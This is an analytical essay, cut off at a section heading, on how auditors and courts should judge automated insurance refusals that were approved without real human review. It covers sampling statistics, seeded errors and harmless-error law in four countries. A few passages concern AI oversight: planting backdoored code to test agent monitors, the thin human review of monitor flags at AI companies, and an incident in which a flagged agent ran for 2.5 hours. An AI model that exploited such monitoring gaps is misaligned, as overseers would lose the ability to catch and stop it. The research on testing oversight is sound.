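Financial auditors have the same problem with managers who sign off a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, addressed it in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The alert covers reviews such as a manager comparing a branch's spending with its budget and looking into large differences. According to the alert, confirming that the manager signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

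The PCAOB wants auditors to find out what the reviewer compared, which differences the reviewer investigated and what resulted. They should also consider whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to do the review. In the alert's example, a company has four branches, and each branch's controller reviews its expenses every month. The auditor obtains the figures that a controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results with the controller's.

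An auditor at the insurer could do the same with a few dozen approvals. For each one, the auditor would ask which documents the officer opened and how she dealt with anything doubtful, then work through the file. The auditor would also compare the summary on the officer's screen with the original documents, since the PCAOB expects auditors to test the reports a review relies on.

Asking the officers whether they read the files is not enough. In a summary of the alert, the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US professional body, warns against relying only on what management tells the auditor. Reviewers can also be sincerely mistaken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks not designed to expose them.

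### Comparing the time spent with the time needed

Review times put an upper limit on how many cases a person can have examined:

*largest possible number of real reviews = total time ÷ shortest time a real review takes*

To find the shortest time, the auditor can time competent officers as they check some of the simplest files. If the fastest check of a file takes 30 seconds, the manager could have checked at most 200 of the 2,000 claims in 100 minutes. That limit applies only to those 100 minutes, so the auditor also has to check whether the manager opened any of the files earlier.

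Comparing review times across files can reveal more than the average time. Someone who reads the documents normally needs longer for 60 pages than for two. If an officer takes about 20 seconds over every claim, whatever its length, she is probably not reading the long ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for supervising AI in software security, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and watching the length of the queue. Ghanem argues that an organisation should stop counting a step as a review when a competent person needs longer than the time available.

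The time an officer has a file open can be too short for a review, but a longer time doesn't prove she reviewed it, because she may leave the file open while she has lunch. A record of the documents she opened is harder to produce by accident. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, some containing one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines from the companies' accounts, and the software logged every lookup. It corrected the figure in all 20 briefs where it had looked up a line that exposed the error. It left 16 errors uncorrected, all in briefs where it had looked up no such line.

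Lijo tested one AI model. People sometimes overlook an error in a document they have open, so an opened invoice is only weak evidence that an officer checked it, though an unopened one is good evidence that she did not.

### Why 99% agreement proves nothing by itself

An insurer may report that its officers agree with the system on 99% of refusals and present this as evidence that the system is accurate or that the officers are checking it. The figure supports neither claim without more information. It depends on three quantities:

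*override rate = m × c + (1 − m) × f*

Here *m* is the share of the machine's refusals that are wrong, *c* is the share of those wrong refusals that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct refusals that reviewers overturn by mistake. Leaving such mistakes aside, two very different pipelines produce the same 1% override rate:

| Per 1,000 proposed refusals | Machine 99% right, careful officers | Machine 96% right, inattentive officers |
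|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong refusals that officers catch | 10 (100%) | 10 (25%) |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 0 | 30 |

An officer who read nothing and overturned one refusal in 100 at random would also agree with the system 99% of the time. With the less accurate system, she would leave about 40 wrong refusals uncorrected in every 1,000.

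An auditor needs to know the machine's error rate to interpret the override rate. Ghanem suggests comparing the two, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is right over thousands of cases but too strict for 100, in which even a careful officer may find nothing to change. If 4% of refusals are wrong and 50 officers each catch 60% of the wrong refusals they review, four or five of the officers would have no overrides in their first 100 cases.

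*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the automated decision, and requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. An auditor can check a reason such as "invoice dated 3 May, cover ended 31 March" against the file. The same sentence repeated across hundreds of approvals gives the auditor little evidence of whether anyone read the claims.

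### Planting errors in the queue

Seeded errors give the auditor cases with known right answers, which the ordinary queue lacks. The insurer's auditor prepares 60 invented claims that the policy clearly covers, gives each a plausible refusal and mixes them into the officers' queue over several weeks. The officers pay 36 and approve the refusal of the other 24, a catch rate of 60%.

With only 60 cases, luck could have moved that figure noticeably. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, allows for this:

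*[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

In this formula, *p* is the proportion in the sample, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 36 out of 60, the interval is about 47% to 71%. To narrow that to about five points either way, the auditor would need about 370 seeded claims.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites two established uses of the method in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays to measure how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples without knowing the correct results, which the regulator knows. Laboratories that fail to do so face sanctions.

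A seeded claim must never affect a real person. If the auditor marked a real customer's valid claim as refused and the officer missed the error, that customer would be wrongly refused. The seeded claims should therefore belong to invented customers, and a block after the officer's step should stop every letter and payment. The auditor keeps the list of seeds, tests the block before starting, and later removes the invented claims from the insurer's statistics. Anthropic took the same precaution in its test of permission prompts, where none of the planted commands could run.

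The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error, such as figures from the wrong period. An auditor who planted mostly easy errors would get an inflated catch rate. One solution is to plant past refusals that the insurer later reversed, with the names and amounts changed.

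Ghanem offers a way to measure the gap between planted and real errors:

*ρ = miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors*

A ρ of 1 means that the reviewer is no worse at finding the machine's own errors than errors from other sources. The officers missed 40% of the planted errors. If other checks showed that they missed 60% of the system's real errors, ρ would be 1.5, and their 60% catch rate on planted errors would overstate how many real errors they catch. This could happen if they see the system's score first and it influences how they read the documents. Ghanem's paper defines the ratio but reports no measurements of it.

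The auditor should also add invented claims that the system was right to refuse, and count how many of them the officer pays. If the auditor seeded only errors, an officer who paid every claim in the queue would catch all 60.

Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual. Pistillo and colleagues note that such tests therefore plausibly overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. The insurer can tell officers that it plants test cases throughout the year without saying when or which cases they are. This is fairer to them than a secret test, and any extra care they take then becomes part of their normal work. The auditor should still treat 60% as more likely too high than too low.

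### Deciding a sample again without seeing the first answer

Seeded errors measure the reviewers, but not how many of the 2,000 refusals were wrong. For that the auditor needs a blind re-decision, in which people decide sampled claims without knowing what the system decided:

1. The auditor draws 300 of the 2,000 claims at random.
2. The auditor restores each file to its state on the day of the refusal, so that documents the customer sent later don't affect the result.
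3. Someone removes the score, the refusal and the manager's approval, and mixes in claims that the system paid.
4. Two experienced officers who have not handled the claims decide each one separately.
5. A third officer settles the claims on which they disagree.
6. The auditor compares the results with the original refusals.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a similar check on a set of cases about decisions under fixed rules. Three people each judged 400 randomly chosen cases without seeing the reference answers, the AI models' judgments or one another's answers, and discussed disagreements only afterwards. But they took the original labels in the data as correct, so their audit could not test those labels. Similarly, the insurer's officers would miss errors in the dates that the extraction sub-agent had read from the documents if they accepted those dates as correct.

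The officers find that the insurer should have paid 12 of the 300 claims, or 4%. The best estimate for all 2,000 is therefore 80 wrong refusals, though by the Wilson formula the number is probably between about 46 and 137, or 2.3% to 6.9%.

The count of 12 wrong refusals depends partly on how the auditor handles disagreement. Suppose both officers would have paid eight of the claims and they disagreed about ten others, four of which the third officer decided in the customer's favour. Without the third officer's decisions, the count could be anywhere from eight to 18. The auditor should report that range along with the 4%, since a claim that divides experienced officers may not have a clear right answer.

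Dropping the disputed claims would be worse. Yorke found that an AI model's accuracy on parliamentary questions rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, with no change to any label, when the calculation kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. Disputed cases tend to be the hard ones, so leaving them out makes any system look better than it is.

Small samples can easily miss errors altogether. If a share *q* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *k* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With 4% wrong, an auditor who read 50 files would have a 13% chance of finding no errors. The risk is greater when errors are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented content. At that rate, a sample of 50 summaries would contain no such error nearly half the time, and an auditor would need to read about 200 for a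 95% chance of seeing one.

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. Lijo gives the 95% limit after *k* cases without an error as 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), which is close to 3 ÷ *k*. If all 300 sampled refusals had been right, the limit would be about 1%, so up to about 20 of the 2,000 people could still have been wrongly refused.

A low error rate doesn't show that anyone reviewed the decisions. The PCAOB cautions that auditors cannot infer that a control works from finding no misstatements in the accounts. If the auditor had re-decided a sample of the officers' 8,000 refusals and found them all correct, that might have been because the scoring program was accurate. To test the officers' review, the auditor has to compare the errors that reached them with the errors they caught.

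### How many refusals the manager should have overturned

The two measurements together give a number to compare with the manager's record. With *N* refusals, an error rate *m* and a catch rate *c*:

*expected overturns = N × m × c = 2,000 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 48*

The manager overturned none. If the cases are independent, the chance of that under a working review is:

*(1 − m × c)^N = (1 − 0.024)^2,000 ≈ e^−49*

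That is less than one in 100 billion billion. The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter much more than others.

The first assumption is that the two rates are accurate. If both are at the low end of their intervals, 2.3% and 47%, a working review would still be expected to overturn about 22 refusals, and the chance of it overturning none is about one in three billion. The catch rate could be lower still if the manager is a weaker reviewer than the officers or if the seeds were too easy. Even at a catch rate of 10%, the expected number is eight and the chance of none is about one in 3,000.

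A simpler check uses only the refusals in the sample. The officers identified 12 wrong refusals, and the manager had approved all 12. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors would have a 0.4^12 chance, or about one in 60,000, of missing all of them. This result still depends on the officers being right about the 12. If they wrongly pay even 1% of claims that deserve a refusal, about three of the 12 would be their mistakes and not the system's.

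Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The formula assumes the manager had a separate chance to catch each wrong refusal. But if they all came from one cause, such as dates with the day and month reversed, a manager who didn't think of that would miss them all. The manager would then have only one real chance, and the probability of catching nothing would be 40%. With five unrelated causes, it would be 0.4^5, or about 1%. The auditor should read the 12 files and sort the errors by cause before quoting a tiny probability.

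If the 12 errors are varied, the auditor can conclude that the manager's approvals were not a working review. The auditor can't tell from the numbers why they weren't. The manager may have read nothing, or may have read the files but believed the letters could no longer be withdrawn. The 4% also doesn't settle whether the missing review matters legally, which depends on the test that applies.

If 4% of the refusals that reached the officers were wrong and the officers caught 60% of those, they should have overturned about 2.4% of the refusals the system proposed, and about 130 of the 8,000 they approved would still be wrong. If the log shows that they overturned only 0.5%, one of those two rates doesn't describe their ordinary work. The 60% may be too high because the officers read more carefully once they suspected a test, or the 4% may be too high because the refusals sent to them were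 wrong less often than the 2,000 that the fault let through.

### Indicators that researchers proposed in 2026

Ghanem's list of indicators covers most of these tests and adds others. One is how many errors reviewers catch when they are periodically tested without the machine, because people who only approve outputs may lose the ability to do the task. Another is the share of decisions for which the reviewer recorded a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. Ghanem also recommends drills to time how quickly someone can stop the system. The paper is a proposal with no experiment, so it doesn't establish which indicators best predict a good review.

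Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose measures for companies that use AI agents in their own research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This count includes flaws that never reach a person, which planting errors only in the reviewers' queue would miss. At the insurer, about 80% of refusals reached an officer, and officers caught 60% of the planted errors. If the errors had been planted before the routing step, about 48% would have been caught, and the test would also have exposed the routing fault.

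Their other main measure adds up the delays between an agent's action and the moment somebody deals with it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before the company stopped the run. A company that published only the three-minute figure would mislead readers about how quickly its review works.

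Companies have tested their automated monitors more than the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo Research planted failures in records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers would miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The company acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated this human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

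The evidence is similarly thin elsewhere. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, reports that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as another control that an organisation must test directly, including its timing and the ways it can fail. This is the right starting point for an auditor, who would not assume the scoring sub-agent was accurate just because the insurer had installed it.

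### What public guidance asks for, and what audit inspectors found

Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they generally expect testing and human oversight but let organisations choose many of the measures and thresholds. One British testing framework gives an illustrative threshold that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The 2,000 refusals would pass because 96% were correct, even though nobody had reviewed them in time. A guide from public audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, which tests whether the program is consistent but not whether a person checked its output.

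Financial audits have a longer record, which shows that auditors can accept a review too readily. *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) reports that PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that did not sufficiently test how managers' reviews were designed and how they worked in practice. The PCAOB's 2013 alert adds that some firms relied heavily on such reviews without considering whether they could catch the errors that mattered, and that others didn't test the computer reports the managers used.

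According to the law firm Davis Polk, the PCAOB had found each year since 2010 that about 15% of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's internal controls. Inspectors found other deficiencies in a further 16%. These percentages cover every kind of control, so they don't measure how often auditors misjudged a human review. In *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016), the Center for Audit Quality still listed this problem and told auditors to keep testing controls that include a review.

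## When a process defect matters to the outcome

If an auditor estimates that 96% of the unreviewed refusals were correct, the insurer will probably argue that the missing review did no harm in those cases. Courts sometimes accept this argument. They generally leave a decision in place unless the process defect is a *material defect*, meaning that it could realistically have changed the outcome. Each legal system sets how likely that change must be.

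### The argument that the customer lost nothing

The insurer's case is strongest for the customer whose insurance lapsed before the loss:

1. Officers review refusals to make sure that they are correct.
2. This refusal was correct.
3. An officer would therefore have approved it.
4. So the customer lost nothing when the insurer skipped the review.

The conclusion is right for this customer, at least as far as money goes, because given the dates, no officer could properly have paid the claim. The argument is much weaker for some of the other 1,999 customers.

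The first premise is incomplete. An officer who reviews refusals can also make an exception for an unusual case, or notice that the program keeps swapping the day and month in dates and have someone fix it. Even if correct results were the only purpose, the insurer would still need the review because it doesn't know in advance which refusals are wrong.

The second premise depends on what the insurer looked at. Suppose the customer with the disputed invoice never sent the bank record showing that she paid the builder, because nobody asked for it. The refusal looks correct from the file alone. An officer might have asked for proof of payment and then paid the claim, so skipping the review may also have kept out the evidence that a review would have changed the outcome. Other decisions have no single correct answer. If the insurer may excuse a late claim for a good reason, two careful officers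 could disagree about whether a reason is good enough.

Proving that an officer would have upheld a refusal doesn't prove that the refusal was right. The auditor estimates that about 80 of the 2,000 refusals were wrong, and that officers would have caught about 48 of them and missed the other 32. Review would have made no difference to those 32 people, but the insurer still owes them money.

### What an absent reviewer would have done

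In *John v Rees* (1969), a dispute inside a local Labour Party, the English judge Robert Megarry gave the best-known warning against the argument that a hearing would change nothing. People who are sure of this have often heard only one side. Megarry wrote that the law has seen many "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and many fixed decisions that changed after discussion.

Megarry was drawing on experience rather than measurement, but the Medicare Advantage appeals support his view, since about four in five succeeded. The insurers had presumably thought those denials were right, so an institution's confidence in its own refusals is poor evidence that they are correct.

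Nobody can observe what the missing review would have decided. One officer might catch 80% of wrong refusals and another 40%, and the insurer may not know which of them would have reviewed the claim. An officer who says months later that she would have refused the claim already knows what her employer decided, so a new decision by an officer who doesn't know the outcome is better evidence.

Sometimes an institution can test whether a missed step mattered by carrying it out late. In a Federal Circuit case, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told a veteran what evidence he needed only after its initial decision on his depression claim. When he received the proper notice, he said he had nothing more to submit, and the board that heard his appeal concluded that the delay had not harmed him. His reply was much better evidence than a guess about what he might have sent.

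Some people would object to a process defect even if everyone knew that the result would have been the same. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, explains that a hearing may give the decision-maker useful information, but also gives a person the experience of being listened to by another human being. The second benefit doesn't depend on who wins. This objection is strong when an agency cancels a hearing. It is weaker in the refusals example, because the officers were supposed to read files and might never have spoken to the customers. The customers still had an interest in somebody considering their claims, but the insurer's policy had not promised them a conversation.

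### Cost and finality

The main reply to these objections is that repeating every defective decision would take time that could be spent helping other people. If an officer needs half an hour for each file, reading all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours. If she caught 60% of the errors, she would correct about 48 refusals, or one for every 21 hours of work. The customer with the lapsed insurance would wait for a new letter and receive the same answer.

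People also need to be able to rely on decisions. If a court cancels planning permission because of a minor defect, the owner may already have started building. Reliance is a weaker reason to let the 2,000 refusals stand, since few people will have made plans that depend on a refusal letter.

The US Supreme Court also said in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) that reversing decisions for harmless errors encourages abuse of the courts and reduces public confidence in them. Justice Souter, however, thought in his dissent that making the agency prove its error harmless would give it a strong incentive to follow the rules. That incentive matters when a review takes time and money, because an insurer saves both if it can skip the review and later say that it would have made no difference.

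### Legal thresholds in four countries

In *Sanders*, the VA sent defective notices to two veterans who claimed disability benefits. Woodrow Sanders said a bazooka explosion in 1944 had eventually blinded his right eye. The VA told him what evidence he needed, but not which parts he had to find himself. The US Supreme Court held this error harmless because he had pursued the claim for decades and never said what further evidence a proper notice would have led him to seek.

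The other veteran, Patricia Simmons, had lost hearing after working near aircraft. The VA had not told her what she needed to prove about her worsening left ear. The judges found some signs that this omission mattered and others that it didn't, and sent her case back to a lower court.

The ruling rejected a rule that had presumed harm unless the VA disproved it. Judges should instead look at the whole record of each case, and the person challenging the decision normally has to show harm, partly because that person is usually at least as well placed as the other side to explain how the error hurt them. Sanders knew what evidence he could have sent. The customers in the refusals example are in a worse position, because the insurer didn't tell them in its letters that it had skipped a review, and they cannot know what an officer would have noticed.

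Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires England's High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. Legal Action Group's *R (Smith) v North Eastern Derbyshire PCT* notes an exception for cases of exceptional public interest. Alastair Wallace explains that courts used to grant a remedy unless the decision would inevitably have been the same, so the section made it easier for public authorities to keep a defective decision.

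Recent judgments have made it harder for an authority to defend a flawed decision by arguing that the outcome would have been the same. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes the case of Hippolyte, a woman from St Lucia who applied to stay in Britain under the Windrush Scheme for Commonwealth families. The Home Secretary refused because repeated travel had broken her continuous residence, and did not consider making an exception. A judge found this unlawful but thought it highly likely that the Home Secretary would have refused anyway. The Court of Appeal overturned that conclusion in 2025 because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done, and the judge had weighed the case in the Home Secretary's place.

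The Court of Appeal's *Bradbury CA Judgment*, also from 2025, concerned a planning committee that granted permission without considering the required assessments. According to UK Human Rights Blog, one of the judges said that an authority is unlikely to satisfy the section if the court cannot tell how the authority would have decided. A confident guess by the authority's lawyer is therefore not enough, so the "highly likely" test favours the authority less than its wording suggests.

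In Australia, the applicant has to show a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different. Administrative Law Matters' *New Material* says the High Court of Australia had struggled with this question for several years, with its judges sometimes disagreeing directly. The judges agreed on common guidance in *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024).

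LPDT, a Vietnamese man, lost his visa after several criminal convictions, and a tribunal refused to restore it. McDonald-Norman's *What If?* explains that the tribunal had misapplied a ministerial direction on how to weigh such cases. Among other mistakes, it found that he had reoffended after being warned about his visa, although there was no evidence that anyone had warned him. A lower court thought these mistakes made no difference because so little weighed in his favour.

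The High Court of Australia disagreed. The mistakes had contributed to an assessment in which the tribunal weighed many factors, and judges should not speculate about how it would have weighed them without the mistakes. As McDonald-Norman stresses, the judges asked whether the outcome *could* have been different, not whether it *would* have been, and described the threshold as "not demanding or onerous".

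CommBar Matters' *An “Undemanding” Standard* reports that in an earlier Australian case, a man named Nathanson succeeded by pointing out that he might have said more about incidents of domestic violence. Unlike Sanders, he did not have to identify the evidence or arguments he would have presented.

Under section 46 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a person cannot have a decision annulled solely because it breached rules on procedure, form or local jurisdiction if it is obvious that the breach did not influence the decision. Before a change in 1996, the section applied only if the authority could not have made any other decision, which excluded most uses of discretion. The section still doesn't cover decisions by an authority with no power over the subject, so whether it applies to an automated decision can depend on whether an officer's approval was a check on the decision or the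 source of authority for it.

### The disputed invoice under all four tests

Suppose a public agency that pays grants for storm repairs uses the same arrangement of agents as the insurer, and a statute requires an officer to review every refusal. The agency refuses a $4,000 claim because the scoring sub-agent marked the invoice as probably false, and no officer reviews the refusal. The claimant still has her bank record at home. If she wins in court, the agency has to decide her claim again, but it may not have to pay.

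| Country | The refusal stands if | Who has to persuade the court | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The error did not harm her | Normally the claimant | She probably wins if she produces the bank record, and may lose if she only points to the missing review |
| England | It is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different | In practice the agency, with evidence | She wins unless the agency can show what its officer would have done |
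| Australia | There was no realistic possibility of a different decision | The claimant, but the threshold is low | She wins, probably even without the bank record |
| Germany | It is obvious that the breach did not influence the decision | In practice the agency, because doubt helps the claimant | She wins, since the refusal depended on a judgment about evidence |

These are predictions, because none of the cases above concerned a skipped check on a program's decision. The countries differ most clearly when nobody can tell what the officer would have done. That uncertainty can defeat the claimant in the United States, but it usually helps her in the other three countries. A claimant whose cover had lapsed before the loss would fail in all four, because the officer would have had nothing to weigh.

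### The auditor's question

Financial auditors grade a failed check by the errors it could have let through. The US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting is the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. It bases the severity of a deficiency on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement in the accounts, and on how large that misstatement could be. Severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a company whose accounts are correct can still have a material weakness, the most serious grade.

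The standard covers financial reporting, but an auditor can apply the same reasoning to the refusals. If the average claim was worth $1,000, the routing fault left $2 million of claims without the review meant to protect them. The auditor's best estimate of what the fault cost customers in one month is much smaller, about $48,000 for the 48 refusals that officers would have corrected. With a less accurate scoring program, the same fault could have cost them far more.

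The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider compensating controls, which are other checks that might catch what the failed one missed. They count only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Customers' right to appeal the insurer's decisions wouldn't count if only 5% appealed, because most wrong refusals would stay in place. The manager's three-second approvals wouldn't count either, though a daily comparison of letters with approvals would have.

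Suppose the auditor had found that all 2,000 refusals were correct. No customer would have lost money, but the fault would be just as serious, because nothing in the pipeline ensured that refusals would be correct without an officer's review. The insurer would have been lucky, or its program would have been unusually accurate that month.

A court and an auditor can therefore reach different conclusions about the same refusal and both be right. The court decides whether to undo that one refusal, and a claimant whose cover had lapsed shouldn't be paid just because the agency has weak controls. The auditor decides whether people can rely on the process, including for future claims and for customers who never complain.

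Problems arise when an institution uses one answer for both questions. If the insurer responds to the audit by showing that a particular refusal was correct, it hasn't addressed the routing fault.

### Why 2,000 harmless-looking defects can harm 48 people

An Australian agency has applied a no-difference test to a batch of automated decisions, so it matters how such a test works for a group. In the refusals example, an officer's review would have had a 2.4% chance (4% × 60%) of correcting any one refusal, and a 97.6% chance of not correcting it.

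If all 2,000 customers went to a court that applied England's test to each of them separately, with these rates as the only evidence, the court would refuse a remedy every time, because 97.6% is "highly likely" on an ordinary reading. It would be right about the effect of the missing review in about 1,952 cases, but it would also turn away about 48 people whom a review would have helped. Given the uncertainty in both rates, that figure of 48 could be as low as about 20 or as high as about 100.

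Each ruling is reasonable on its own evidence, but together they imply that the review would have helped nobody, which is almost certainly false. This resembles the lottery paradox, in which it is reasonable to expect any particular ticket to lose but not to conclude that every ticket will.

Part of the solution is to look more closely at the cases, because 2.4% is only an average. Suppose 200 of the refusals depended on a disputed document, and 60 of the 80 wrong refusals were among them:

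| | Refusals | Wrong | Officers would have corrected | Chance for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed document | 200 | 60 | 36 | 18% |
| No disputed document | 1,800 | 20 | 12 | 0.7% |

There is now an 18% chance that the review would have helped a customer with a disputed invoice, so a court could hardly call the missing review harmless on the figures alone. Her file might raise or lower that chance substantially. A careful case-by-case test can therefore find many of the 48 people, if someone reads their files instead of relying on the average.

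Most of those files would never reach a court, though. If 5% of the customers challenged their refusals, and people with good claims were no more likely to do so than anyone else, only two or three of the 48 would be tested.

Evidence from the whole batch may also reveal a cause that a single file does not show. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that officials' excessive trust in a program is more likely to show up in data on many decisions than in one case. They add that public bodies often don't collect or publish data detailed enough to show it. A claimant with only her own file may be unable to prove a pattern that the agency could find in its records.

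One way to deal with uncertainty about individuals is to compensate each person in proportion to the chance that the defect harmed them. Compensation for unfair dismissal in English law works similarly. *Sillifant v Powell Duffryn Timber Ltd* (1983) rejected an "all or nothing" approach, so a tribunal can reduce the compensation by a percentage if the employer might have dismissed the person even after a fair procedure. In *V v Hertfordshire County Council and Another* (2015), an appeal tribunal criticised a lower tribunal for asking whether the employer could have dismissed the person fairly instead of how likely it was to have done so.

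This works reasonably well for one employee whose prospects nobody can reconstruct, but it would work badly for the 2,000 customers. Each would receive 2.4% of a $1,000 claim, or $24. The total of $48,000 would match the estimated harm, but more than $46,000 of it would go to people whose claims the insurer had rightly refused. The 48 people whom a review would have helped would each get $24 instead of $1,000. The insurer can do better by reading the files, since they still exist.

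The batch figures are a good reason to start that work, because they show that the missing review almost certainly cost some customers money, and roughly how many. They also show that the 200 disputed cases are the place to begin. At half an hour a file, those cases would take 100 hours and yield about 36 corrections, or one for every three hours. The other 1,800 would take 900 hours and yield about 12, or one for every 75 hours. An insurer might reasonably use a quicker check for the second group, such as having a program compare policy dates and send only the unclear cases to an officer, but it would be unreasonable to tell those customers that the fault had harmed none of them.

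Batch figures could also affect who has to prove what. Sales suggests that if there are signs of a systemic fault in an automated system, a court might require the public authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because the authority has that information. He notes that English courts have no formal process for examining a group of cases that share an algorithm, and suggests pilot cases or group litigation. In the United States, a measured correction rate could support a general finding about which errors tend to do harm. The Supreme Court has said that courts may sometimes let such findings influence later cases, but not control them.

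A serious objection to giving judges this task comes from a 2021 ruling, cited by Sales, in which the UK Supreme Court warned that courts are poorly equipped to judge statistically how much risk of unfairness in a policy is acceptable. But that ruling concerned whether a government policy was itself lawful. Where a statute requires an officer's review and the log shows that 2,000 people didn't get one, the breach is clear without any statistics. The court would need the figures only to decide whether the agency should have to look at files other than the claimant's. The figures cannot show that any particular customer was one of the 48, so someone still has to open her file before the agency can tell her whether it owes her money.

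## Approval after the fact

If only the insurer's staff may refuse a claim, the manager's approvals might give the 2,000 refusals the authority they lacked. But the approvals don't make up for the missing review unless the manager read the claims.

American court cases on late approval have mostly involved decisions made by someone who lacked the authority to make them. Courts often let an official who has that authority approve the decision afterward, and some judges have accepted approvals that may have been given without real review. An institution defending late approvals would probably cite these rulings first.

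### Ratification and its conditions

Ratification comes from agency law, the law about people who act for others. Suppose an office assistant orders 20 laptops in her employer's name without permission to buy anything. The employer owes nothing. If the employer then reviews the order and accepts it, both the employer and the seller have to honour it, and the law treats the assistant as having had permission from the start. Lawyers say the approval "relates back" to the day of the order. Ratification treats the earlier act as meeting the existing legal requirement, whereas Parliament made HMRC's notices valid by changing the requirement.

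Judge Richardson listed the conditions in the Fourth Circuit's *Wille v. Lutnick* (2025), a federal appeals case about dolphins. He took them from the second edition of the Restatement of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow:

- The ratifier shows that they accept the act as authorised.
- The ratifier had the power to authorise the act when it took place, and still has it when approving it.
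- The law doesn't require the ratifier to perform the act personally, as some states require people to sign their own wills.
- The person who acted claimed to be acting for the ratifier.
- The ratifier knows the material facts.
- The approval comes before the other party withdraws, before circumstances change so much that the result would be unfair to that party, and before that party's rights become fixed.

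The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, once failed to meet the second condition. It asked the US Supreme Court to hear a case before getting the necessary permission from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in that court, who gave it only after the filing deadline. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Court held that this was too late, because by then the Solicitor General could not have filed the request either.

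The knowledge condition mainly protects the ratifier. An employer who thinks it is accepting an order for 20 laptops should not have to pay for 200. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement's third edition, ratifiers can avoid being bound for lack of knowledge only if they didn't realise they lacked the facts. A manager who knows they haven't read the claims could therefore still bind the insurer. This rule is fair to a laptop seller who wants the order to stand, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim was refused and who needed somebody to read it.

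### The case for accepting a rubber stamp

The best argument for accepting a late approval as it stands comes from *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996). According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Legi-Tech copied political donors' names from reports filed with the commission and sold them to subscribers, although the law forbids commercial use of that information. The FEC investigated, tried to settle and then sued.

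While the case was pending, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in another case that the FEC's structure was unconstitutional because two officers of Congress sat on it as non-voting members. The FEC removed them, ratified its earlier decisions and continued the lawsuit.

Legi-Tech wanted the case dismissed, but the D.C. Circuit thought that starting again would achieve nothing. Most of the commissioners who had voted to sue were still there, and the judges found it "virtually inconceivable" that they would decide differently. The judges answered the complaint that the new vote might be a rubber stamp by saying that, given human nature, starting again promised "no more detached and 'pure' consideration" of the case. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes this answer in *Alfa International Seafood v. Ross* (2017). The D.C. Circuit also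 would not examine the commissioners' private deliberations unless someone claimed that a commissioner was actually biased. It therefore took the ratification at face value, and Legi-Tech eventually received a $20,000 penalty.

The argument about human nature is a good one, since people who have made up their minds seldom start over when a court tells them to. If judges demanded signs of deeper reflection, agencies would probably write longer documents and reach the same decisions. Yan's experiment with trainee teachers gives this some support, because rereading a scenario did not fully undo the effect of misleading advice.

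The judges were less sure of their solution than later courts have been. Poon (2023) points out in *Ratification of Rules as Retroactive Rulemaking* that they saw no ideal remedy, chose one at their discretion and accepted that Legi-Tech might still suffer some prejudice.

### From *Legi-Tech* to *Moose Jooce*

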